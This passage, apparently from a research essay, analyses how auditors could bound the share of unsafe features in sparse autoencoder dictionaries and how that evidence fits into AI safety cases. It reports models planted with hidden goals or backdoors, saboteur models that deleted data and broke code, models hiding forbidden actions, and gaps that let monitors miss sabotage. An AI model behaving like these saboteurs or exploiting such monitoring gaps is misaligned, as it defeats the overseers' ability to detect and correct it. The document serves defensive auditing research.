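A latent's attribution would equal the effect of ablating it if the rest of the model were linear. In their case studies, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the two, and they often used attribution to choose which latents to ablate.

Attribution fails when a small change and a large one have very different effects. In the example of the two harmful latents, the probability is already 99.8%, so a small change in the log-odds barely affects it. Attribution therefore assigns each latent an effect of about 1 percentage point, but ablating one lowers the probability by 11.7 points, and ablating both lowers it by 88.

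Measuring log-odds instead of probability would fix this example, since each latent would then contribute exactly 4, but it cannot fix the same problem inside the model. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an attention head, a component that determines which earlier tokens to draw information from. If the head already gives almost all its weight to one token, a small change in its inputs has little effect, so attribution tends to underestimate the effect of removing those inputs entirely.

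Another failure arises when researchers estimate how latents affect one another to draw attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through latents at several layers. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied dictionaries that keep only the highest-scoring latents on each token, 16 out of 32,768 in one case. Removing a latent shifts the scores at the next layer, which can change the set of latents kept there. This happened in 74 to 89% of removals across five pairs of dictionaries. A standard attribution graph keeps the original set, and for one pair its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

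Li cut the error to 0.121 by choosing the top 16 again from the predicted scores. However, on a test of whether verbs agreed with their subjects, the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output. The latents that entered or left the top 16 implied a larger change in the activations than the model made. A method that better predicts which latents change may therefore not give better weights for an audit. Auditors who want effects on the output can take the gradient of the output without passing through a second dictionary.

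Estimates from attribution graphs have also proved incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe a study that estimated the effects of all latents in parallel and kept only the latents with large effects. The circuits interpreted in that study had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone matched the full model's performance on the task. Many small effects can evidently add up to a large part of a behaviour.

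Graphs also take a lot of compute, because each one needs an attribution for every active latent at every token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) calls 100 prompts a substantial evaluation for this reason. Even if each prompt had 500 tokens, an average live latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would fire only about once across the whole set, which is too few times to estimate its typical effect.

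### Forcing a latent on

With the usual form of steering, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the effect of a latent at strength $\alpha$ is

$$S_i(x,\alpha)=M(x+\alpha d_i)-M(x)$$

Unlike ablation and attribution, steering can reveal the effect of a latent that is inactive on the test prompts, which makes it attractive for finding rare dangers. But it requires a separate run for every combination of latent, prompt and strength, and a person or an automated grader has to grade the answers. Steering with each of 12 million live latents at one strength, on 44 prompts like those in OpenAI's misalignment study, would produce 528 million answers.

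The strength is also hard to standardise. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* asks whether the same coefficient has a similar effect for different latents, or whether the best coefficient differs between them. If it differs, a ranking at one fixed coefficient partly reflects how close that coefficient is to each latent's best one.

Latents that look relevant from the text they fire on may be poor at steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent an input score, for whether it fires on the words most closely tied to its direction, and an output score, for whether amplifying it makes the model write those words. Latents with high output scores were significantly better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. An audit that weighted latents by how well they steer the model could therefore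 give little weight to some with alarming labels.

Steering with one latent may also disturb others. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict, before any steering, how stable a latent's effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread. Reliable predictions would let auditors run the resource-intensive tests on fewer latents.

### The unsafe share of the total effect

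With a measure in place, auditors can define an effect-weighted share in the same way as a firing-weighted one. Let $E_i$ be the average of $|\Delta_i|$ over all tokens in a stated set of text, counting tokens where the latent is silent as zero. The unsafe share of the total effect is

$$W=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}E_i}{\sum_i E_i}$$

Without the absolute value, a latent that pushes towards an answer on some prompts and away from it on others could appear to have no effect. But taking the absolute value also counts protective effects. If auditors judge latents by topic, one that fires on dangerous subjects and makes the model refuse will raise the unsafe share. Auditors could instead measure the effect on a specific harmful behaviour and count only pushes towards it.

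To bound $W$, inspectors draw latents with probability proportional to $E_i$, allowing repeats. Each draw selects an unsafe latent with probability $W$, so $n$ clean draws again give an upper bound of about $3/n$. After 1,000 clean draws, unsafe latents account for at most 0.30% of the total effect, at 95% confidence. This bound is on an average over the text, so if the text were a million answers with equal total effects, unsafe latents could still account for the entire effect in 3,000 of them.

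Ablating every latent to find these probabilities would be too slow, so auditors would probably use attribution instead. The bound then applies to the share of attribution. If every latent's ablation effect were between half and five times its attribution, a bound of 0.30% on the attribution share would become a bound of 2.9% on the ablation share. A latent with a large ablation effect but no attribution would make this conversion invalid, because the inspectors would never draw it.

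Attribution has one clear advantage over counting firings. If a dictionary replaces an unsafe latent with two identical copies that split its activation, the number of unsafe firings doubles, but the copies' attributions add up to the original one, so the unsafe share of total attribution does not change.

The following invented dictionary has five latents, two of them unsafe. The effects are absolute changes in log-odds.

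| Latent | Judgement | Firings per 1,000 tokens | Average effect per firing | Total effect per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Safe | 600 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Travel | Safe | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Computer code | Safe | 150 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Flattering the user | Unsafe | 49 | 1 | 49 |
| Secret trigger phrase | Unsafe | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| All five | | 1,000 | | 100 |

If every latent counts equally, 40% of the dictionary is unsafe. The unsafe share is 5% when latents are weighted by firings, because the punctuation latent fires so often, and 54% when they are weighted by effect on the output. Most of the increase from 5% to 54% comes from the flattery latent, which has 4.9% of the firings and 49% of the effect. If the auditors decided that flattery was harmless, the three shares would fall to 20%, 0.1% and 5%.

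### Latents that act only on a rare trigger

The trigger latent in this example has the strongest effect each time it fires, but its share of the total effect depends on how often the trigger occurs. If it fired once in a million tokens instead of once in a thousand, its share of the total effect would fall from 5% to about 0.005%, even though it would still be one of the five latents.

In a real dictionary the share would be smaller still. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 12 million live latents, with 300 active per token. If an average firing changes the log-odds by 0.1, the total effect is 30 per token. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens and changes the log-odds by 10 contributes an average of one millionth per token, so an effect-weighted draw selects it with a probability of one in 30 million. That is 100 times the probability under a firing-weighted draw, but lower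 than the one in 12 million under a uniform draw. If the trigger never occurs in the auditors' text, the latent has no measured effect and effect-weighted sampling cannot select it.

Changing how researchers summarise the effects doesn't necessarily help. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used attribution to decide which latents to carry over when they retrained a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The attributions on individual tokens had a few extreme values, so they scored each latent by its 99th percentile, which is less sensitive to a single outlier than the maximum is. In each round they kept the smallest set of latents that made up 90% of the candidates' total score. Of the roughly 65,000 latents in the dictionary, 197 were in this set in both the sixth and seventh rounds, the last two.

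This method suits their purpose of finding consistently useful latents, but it would be a poor choice for a safety audit. Most latents in a large dictionary fire on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, so their 99th-percentile effect is zero, however large their effect is when they fire.

Auditors could instead divide a latent's total effect by its number of firings. The trigger latent would then rank first in the five-latent example, but auditors would still need text on which it fires. Many rare latents would also have only one or two measurements, so with millions of latents, some harmless ones would rank near the top by chance.

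### Average and largest effects

For rare dangers, a more relevant quantity is the largest effect a latent could have on any input in a set $X$:

$$L_i=\max_{x\in X}|\Delta_i(x)|$$

A latent that is harmless on a billion texts and disastrous on one would have a high $L_i$. No one can calculate $L_i by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{2300}$ texts of 500 tokens. Auditors have to search for bad inputs, and the worst one they find gives only a lower bound on $L_i$.

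Research on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights rather than its activations into parts, gives an idea of how much the result can depend on the search. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a part as causally unimportant on an input if removing it, partly or fully, leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network to predict the importance of each part on each token, from 0 to 1. During training, they removed the parts predicted to be unimportant in many combinations, some random and some chosen by an adversarial search to do as much damage as possible. In a model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 parts remained in use, with an average of 205 needed per token.

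They then tested how much damage a search could do by removing only parts that the network had rated unimportant. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. An auditor who stopped at 20 steps would have underestimated the possible damage by a factor of at least 48. This search was over combinations of parts, but a search for inputs that make a single latent dangerous could have the same problem.

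A high maximum can also be a false alarm. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition should withstand every combination of removals, because an adversary can exploit random interference from circuits the model is not using. Similarly, a latent for dates could turn an answer into nonsense if someone forced it far beyond its normal strength, so by this measure it might look as dangerous as a latent for deception.

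Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals someone would realistically make, and on which inputs. Auditors could likewise restrict $X$ to a stated set of attacks and keep activations within the range the model reaches by itself. They could then report the average effect, the largest effect found, and how long they searched. This would reduce false alarms but would not give an upper bound, because a longer search might find a larger effect.

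### A method from financial auditing

Financial auditors use monetary-unit sampling to bound a total amount when the items differ greatly in size. Each unit of money is a separate sampling unit, as *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020) explains. An auditor picks dollars at random from a company's records and checks the invoice that each one belongs to, so an invoice for $10,000 is 100 times as likely to be checked as one for $100.

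Suppose a fraction $m$ of the recorded dollars does not exist. Every false dollar belongs to an invoice with an error, so a randomly drawn dollar belongs to such an invoice with probability at least $m$. The chance that $n$ draws all land on correct invoices is at most $(1-m)^n$, which gives the usual upper bound on $m$ of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. If a company records $10 million of sales and 300 draws all land on correct invoices, the sales are overstated by at most about $99,000, at the same confidence.

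The calculation works because the possible loss on an invoice can't exceed its recorded value. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, define an item's error as a fraction of its recorded value and assume that this fraction lies between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for a sale, which at worst brings in nothing. The audit tests in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) also require known limits on the error. But a debt can be understated by more than its recorded value. If a company records a $1 million debt as $1, an auditor sampling by recorded value will almost certainly miss it.

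A latent with a rare trigger is like that debt. Its average effect is tiny, but this puts no ceiling on the harm it could do. To copy the financial method, auditors would need a number $C_i$ for every latent that is certain to be at least as large as its harm. They could then draw latents in proportion to $C_i$, and after $n$ clean draws the total harm from unsafe latents would be at most about

$$\frac{3}{n}\sum_i C_i$$

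If any latent could contribute to a catastrophe, the only safe choice might be to give them all the same ceiling. The method then reduces to uniform sampling, and drawing 1,000 of 12 million latents without finding an unsafe one would still allow up to 36,000 times the harm of one catastrophic latent.

A tighter ceiling is available for a narrower kind of harm, in which removing a single latent would change the model's answer. Removal cannot change the answer in a conversation where the latent never fires, so the fraction of conversations in which it fires is a ceiling on the fraction of answers that depend on it. If an average conversation activates 10,000 different latents, these ceilings add up to 10,000 across all latents. After 1,000 clean draws, the bound would be an average of 30 unsafe latents per conversation whose individual removal changes the answer, which is too high to be reassuring.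 Lowering the bound to one per 100 conversations would take about three million clean draws, though many would repeat latents already judged.

Even that bound would cover only conversations like those in the sample. It would count a rude word and a leaked password as equally serious and miss latents that can substitute for each other. Bounding real harm would require a limit on how bad any one answer could be. That limit depends on what the model is allowed to do and cannot be derived from the dictionary.

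Other parts of the financial method transfer more easily. Shekhar and colleagues note that an auditor who wants complete certainty can check items from the largest down and stop when the rest make up a small enough share of the total. Inspectors could similarly read the latents with the largest effects until they had covered 90% of the total effect, then take 1,000 effect-weighted draws from the rest. If they found nothing unsafe, the bound on the unsafe share of the total effect would be 0.03% instead of 0.30%.

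Shekhar and colleagues also let auditors use an AI system's predictions about which items contain errors. Accurate predictions reduce the number of checks needed, and the method learns to ignore predictions that are unrelated to the errors. For a dictionary, the predictions could come from automatic labels.

The method also lets the auditor stop at any time without raising the error rate. For each possible size of the total error, the auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against that size being correct. If the size is correct, the chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 dollars is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out any size for which it does.

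However, an implementation may perform worse than the theory predicts. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested a version of this method on four datasets containing wrong labels, with 100 runs on each and up to 5,000 checks per run. The method's range contained the true value at every check in 97 or 98 runs on three of the datasets, but in only 90 on the fourth. Auditors should test an implementation on lists where they already know every answer before using it on a dictionary.

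## What a safety argument can do with the bound

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI model is safe to use in a stated setting. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to writing a similar document, called an affirmative case, for future models above a certain capability threshold. The case has to identify the most immediate risks from a model that pursues misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Its evidence would cover what the model can do, how well aligned it is, and safeguards such as monitoring. A bound on unsafe latents could be part of the evidence about alignment, but the argument would need several more steps to conclude that the model is safe.

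### From a clean sample to a safe model

A safety argument from a clean random sample might make the claims below. Each claim after the first needs an extra premise to follow from the one before it.

| Claim | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| Few latents in the dictionary are unsafe | Inspectors drew at random from the full list and recognise a known share of unsafe latents |
| Few of the model's features are unsafe | The dictionary captures nearly all features and does not divide the safe ones much more finely |
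| Unsafe features have little effect on the output | No small group of features can have a large effect |
| The model seldom does serious harm | Real use resembles the test inputs, even when attackers write the prompts, and the harm is not concentrated in a few answers |
| Serious harm is unlikely over the whole period of use | The model has few enough uses, or other safeguards stop the harm |

Inspectors can do the most to support the premise about how features are sampled and judged, because they design that procedure. The other premises depend on the dictionary, the model and the people who use it. The weakest step is probably the inference that unsafe features have little effect because there are few of them, since OpenAI needed only ten latents out of 2.1 million to steer GPT-4o into misalignment.

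Showing that serious harm is rare per conversation also falls far short of showing that it is unlikely to happen at all. If one conversation in a million ended in serious harm, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about ten cases a day. Keeping the chance of even one catastrophe below 5% over a billion conversations would require a probability per conversation below about one in 20 billion.

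If an auditor gave each of the five premises an independent 90% chance of being true, the whole argument would have only a 59% chance of holding. A false premise would leave the claim of safety unsupported, though the model might still be safe.

A Bayesian calculation also shows how little a clean sample can add. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that ten of its 12 million live latents would be involved in it. A random sample of 1,000 would miss all ten 99.92% of the time, so a clean sample should lower the auditor's estimate only to 9.99%. If the behaviour would have involved 1% of all latents, the same sample would lower the estimate from 10% to about one in 200,000.

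Safety cases also tend to address specific dangers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covers separate pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, leaving backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, or copying itself out of the company's control. A single prevalence figure for a dictionary doesn't correspond to any of these. Auditors could fix a criterion for one pathway, such as latents that make the model write backdoors when steered, but even if a sample of 1,000 contained no such latents, the dictionary could still contain 36,000 of them.

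Working on a real model seems to have made such gaps harder to ignore. The speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes earlier exercises in writing detailed cases for hypothetical models. The speaker says the team's focus changed "quite dramatically" when it had to establish exactly what security and interpretability evidence existed for current models.

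### Monitoring particular features

One proposal for using dictionaries in a safety case is to watch particular features rather than count them. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse (2024) outlined three hypothetical arguments for models at Anthropic's AI Safety Level 4, meaning models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting autonomously. One argument relies on interpretability, another on restricting and monitoring a model that might be hostile, and the third on checking that training does not reward deception. Grosse did not offer them as company policy and thought none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

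In the interpretability sketch, the developer uses sparse autoencoders or a similar technique to find features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, which should almost never fire in ordinary use. If they fire more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in certain contexts. The central claim is that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering this monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session.

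The developer would also steer features to see whether the model behaves differently when it represents its situation as a test. To check the tools, one team would deliberately train misaligned models, and another would try to detect the misalignment.

The central claim requires the watched features to be necessary for sabotage. Ablation offers some evidence for this. If removing a feature stops a deliberately misaligned model from misbehaving, that model presumably needed it. But another model might reach the same behaviour through a different combination of features, or through something the dictionary failed to capture. Even if removal worked in all of 20 misaligned models, the formula for a clean sample gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of such models that could misbehave without the feature. That bound assumes the 20 are a random sample of the misaligned models that could arise,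 and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

A prevalence bound could support this argument only indirectly. If a developer has a watchlist of 40 unsafe latents and finds no others in a random sample of 1,000 latents from the rest of the dictionary, the watchlist may be complete, or it may omit 36,000 unsafe latents. In the second case, the developer is watching about 0.1% of the unsafe latents. The bound is compatible with both cases, but only a complete watchlist would support a claim that sabotage always triggers the monitor.

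The withdrawal rule also requires extremely precise latents. On a service that handles a trillion tokens a day, a latent that fires by mistake once in a billion tokens would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. To show at 95% confidence that a latent fires by mistake at most once in a trillion tokens, the developer would have to run it on about three trillion harmless tokens without it firing. This calculation uses the rule of three on a sample of tokens instead of latents.

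Finding features of high concern is an open problem, partly because a dictionary has so few examples to learn them from. Grosse accepts that no single feature may be a good enough sign of malign behaviour, and suggests a rule that combines several. For example, the alarm might go off when a feature for intending a harmful plan fires and the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character do not. The argument could also use circuits instead of features.

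A count of individual unsafe latents is less relevant because latents can also be unsafe in combination. Twelve million latents form about 72 trillion pairs, so if inspectors read 1,000 random pairs and judged them all safe, the 0.30% bound would still allow more than 200 billion unsafe pairs. Inspectors could sample only pairs that fire together on real text, but a single token with 300 active latents has about 45,000 such pairs.

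UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also says a safety case could use interpretability to detect misalignment, with a red team or other evidence to support its accuracy. Auditors could test random sampling in the same way, by applying it to models with and without a planted problem. If the problem depended on ten latents, they should expect nearly identical bounds for both.

### Comparing two models

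Random samples are better suited to comparing the prevalence of unsafe latents between models, or between stages of training, than to estimating its absolute level. Some of the errors that make an absolute figure hard to interpret affect both sides of a comparison equally. For example, if inspectors recognise 60% of unsafe latents in both dictionaries and raise no false alarms, both measured fractions will be too low but their ratio will be right.

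The difficulty is sample size. Let the prevalence be $p$ in the first dictionary and $2p$ in the second, with $n$ latents drawn from each. The difference between the two sample fractions is $p$ on average, and its variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)+2p(1-2p)}{n}=\frac{3p-5p^2}{n}$$

To report an increase with a 5% risk of a false alarm, inspectors need an observed difference of at least 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of seeing one that large, the true difference must be a further 0.842 standard errors above that, or 2.487 in all. Setting $p$ equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

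$$n\approx 6.18\left(\frac{3}{p}-5\right)$$

| Prevalence in the first dictionary | Prevalence in the second | Latents needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 340 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,820 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 185,000 |

For rare unsafe latents, each sample needs about $18.5/p$ latents, so inspectors should expect to find about 18 unsafe ones in the first sample and 37 in the second. An exact test is safer with counts this small, but it needs samples roughly a tenth larger. At five minutes per latent, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take one person about a year and a half.

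With smaller samples, even a fourfold increase in observed prevalence can be due to chance. Inspectors might read 1,000 latents from each model and find one unsafe latent in the first and four in the second. If the two models had the same prevalence, at least four of the five unsafe latents would fall in the second sample 19% of the time. If the first sample had none, the second would need five for the increase to be significant at the 5% level.

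False alarms make the comparison much harder because they don't cancel in the ratio. If inspectors catch 60% of unsafe latents but also flag 1% of safe ones, a rise in true prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the share of flagged latents only from 1.06% to 1.12%. Detecting that difference would take about 380,000 latents from each dictionary, 20 times as many as with perfect judgement.

The two dictionaries must also be comparable. Auditors would need to train them at the same layer, with the same settings and on the same text, and hide from the judges which model each latent comes from. Random starting values also affect a dictionary, so auditors would have to train several for each model and check that the difference between the models exceeds the differences between dictionaries trained on the same model. If a developer tests 20 stages of training against the first, and each test has a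 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64% if the tests were independent. A stricter threshold for each stage would reduce that chance but require larger samples.

A finetuned model has the same list of neurons as its base model, so working with neurons avoids the problem of retraining dictionaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a finetuned model with its counterpart in the base model. The finetuned models had learned behaviours such as backdoors and emergent misalignment, and the comparison helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in them.

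This was a search, but inspectors could also draw matched neurons at random. If 0.1% of neurons had become unsafe and none had become safe, a random sample of 6,700, each judged in both models, would have an 80% chance of containing at least five that changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, five changes would all be towards unsafe only once in 32 times. Judging the same neurons in both models would take 13,400 judgements, compared with 37,000 for two separate samples, as long as the judges are consistent enough not to report changes that didn't happen.

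Shone and Dunlap also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In the cases they sampled for *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the name "John" whether the prompt is about the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John, so judges in a comparison would have to look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it.

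The prevalence of unsafe latents can rise without the model becoming more dangerous. Under a topic criterion, safety training could increase the number of latents counted as unsafe by giving the model more ways to recognise requests it should refuse. Auditors would have to examine what changed before drawing a conclusion.

### Planning and checking other inspections

A small random sample can help a developer decide how much inspection to do. Suppose a pilot sample of 1,000 latents contains five unsafe ones. The best estimate is then that 60,000 of 12 million live latents are unsafe, with an upper bound of about 126,000. If it takes two hours of experiments to find out what each unsafe latent does, one person would need about 60 years to examine the estimated number and 126 years to examine the upper bound. The developer might examine only the latents with the largest effects, or narrow the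 criterion and test it on a fresh sample.

The pilot also gives a baseline for judging a directed search. If inspectors read 5,000 candidates from the search and find 40 unsafe, its success rate is 0.8%, only 1.6 times the 0.5% rate from random draws. If the random rate were 0.01%, the same search result would be 80 times the random rate.

A random sample can also be used to estimate how much a search missed, because every unsafe latent in the full dictionary has the same chance of being sampled, however hard it is to find. Comparing two searches doesn't work well because they tend to find the same easy latents. If the random sample contains 12 unsafe latents and the search had already found nine of them, the search probably found about three-quarters of the unsafe latents that inspectors can recognise. The lower limit at 95% confidence is 47%.

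The inspectors can also learn from the three missing latents what kind of feature their search overlooked. If all three concern blackmail and nobody had written search prompts about blackmail, the inspectors can now search for that category. Rarity is again the obstacle, because at a prevalence of 0.1% they would need to read about 12,000 random latents to find 12 unsafe ones.

Random sampling finds common problems quickly. If a training mistake had affected 2% of latents in some recognisable way, 150 random inspections would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected latent, even if nobody had suspected the mistake.

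### Searching for planted problems

Directed searches have had more direct tests, in which researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check whether the auditors found it. Marks and colleagues published one such auditing game in 2025, an open-ended investigation of a model trained to have a hidden goal. Later that year, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* introduced three AI agents that audit models on their own, and used this game as one of three test environments. One of the agents has tools for chatting with the model and analysing data, among other tools.

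*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly about its hidden behaviour does not reveal it. The researchers built an investigator agent and varied its tools. The most effective tools used other models to write diverse prompts for the target, which suggests that well-chosen behavioural tests can be more useful to an auditor than inspecting internal units.

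Auditing success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and models better trained not to confess were harder to audit. A success rate from such a test is therefore hard to apply to a problem that arose by accident.

The number of distinct behaviours also limits the evidence. If a method succeeded on all 56 models, the formula for a clean sample would give an upper bound of 5.2% on its failure rate. But models with the same behaviour may be easy or hard for the same reasons. Counting only the 14 behaviours as separate draws raises the bound to 19%, and even that bound holds only if they are typical of hidden behaviours.

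Anthropic ran a blind game in 2026 with three saboteur models and two harmless ones. The saboteurs deleted data, broke code with unwanted changes, or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when Anthropic's own staff used them. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, ran a lighter version of the company's pre-deployment audit and had to predict which models were the saboteurs. This was a basic test, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. An auditor who knew there were three saboteurs would also have had a one in ten chance of guessing all three.

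Inspecting latents at random would be a poor way to play this game if each saboteur's behaviour depended on only a few latents. Weighting latents by how often they fire would help only if the firing rates were measured on text that included Anthropic's internal work, where the sabotage took place.

### How much reliability to expect

The disagreement about what to do with partial evidence goes beyond sampling. Olah hoped that a full list of features would support claims about what a model will never do. Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are on course to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. By highly reliable, he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

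Nanda used to accept the opposite argument. A capable deceptive model could imitate good behaviour perfectly, but faking its internal processes seems much harder, so only interpretability seemed able to reveal the truth. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools have serious errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. He also doubts that anyone could rigorously prove that a model has no deception circuits, because a search might have missed them.

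He still wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. If a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of deceptive acts and an internal monitor misses 50%, together they miss 10% if their errors are independent. If the internal monitor also misses every act that the first one misses, together they still miss 20%. A prevalence bound cannot serve as a monitor because it doesn't flag particular acts, but a random sample could uncover a kind of unsafe latent that an internal monitor should watch.

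One commenter challenged the post's pessimism by proposing to run only the part of the model that people understand. With a dictionary, this would mean switching off every latent that nobody had read and leaving out whatever the reconstruction missed. The unread latents could then do no harm, so nobody would need a bound on how many were unsafe, but the model might lose much of its ability. Another commenter objected that existing explanations account for at most about 20 to 50% of the small parts of models they cover. A separate reply warned that a dictionary's reconstruction could carry hidden information in the exact values of the activations, or in latents whose labels are slightly wrong.

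The other challenge was that full enumeration may be unnecessary, because developers mainly need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. This is close to comparing two models, and random samples could help only if deception had a common internal sign. If the relevant latents made up one in a million, detecting a doubling would take about 18.5 million latents from each dictionary, more than the 12 million live ones in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The number of latents about deception may also be a poor measure of how often a model deceives people.

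AI systems may make complete inspection more realistic. Nanda accepts that large numbers of highly capable AI systems could one day inspect every latent in detail, though he would probably give them other safety work first. Cammarata is more optimistic about current networks and recommends that researchers study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at a scale people could not manage. Inspecting every unit would eliminate sampling error, but the inspectors could still misjudge units or miss anything the units fail to represent. If the AI inspectors might be deceptive, people would also need to check their reports, and could do so by checking a random sample.

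*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Google DeepMind's team has turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for advanced AI going well and measures progress with empirical feedback. At Anthropic, Lindsey gives several reasons for a similar shift over the year to December 2026. One is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their words may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions.

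These questions concern what a model was representing on a particular occasion, which the fraction of unsafe latents does not show. Natural language autoencoders are one tool for answering them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. On a benchmark with an intentionally misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

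Such a tool has no list of latents to sample, but auditors could draw activations at random from a stated set of conversations and read the descriptions. If none of 3,000 descriptions contained a sign of hidden evaluation awareness, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the activations in that set have a description that does. This bound would again depend on whether the descriptions were accurate, and in a set of a billion tokens, up to a million activations could still have such a description.
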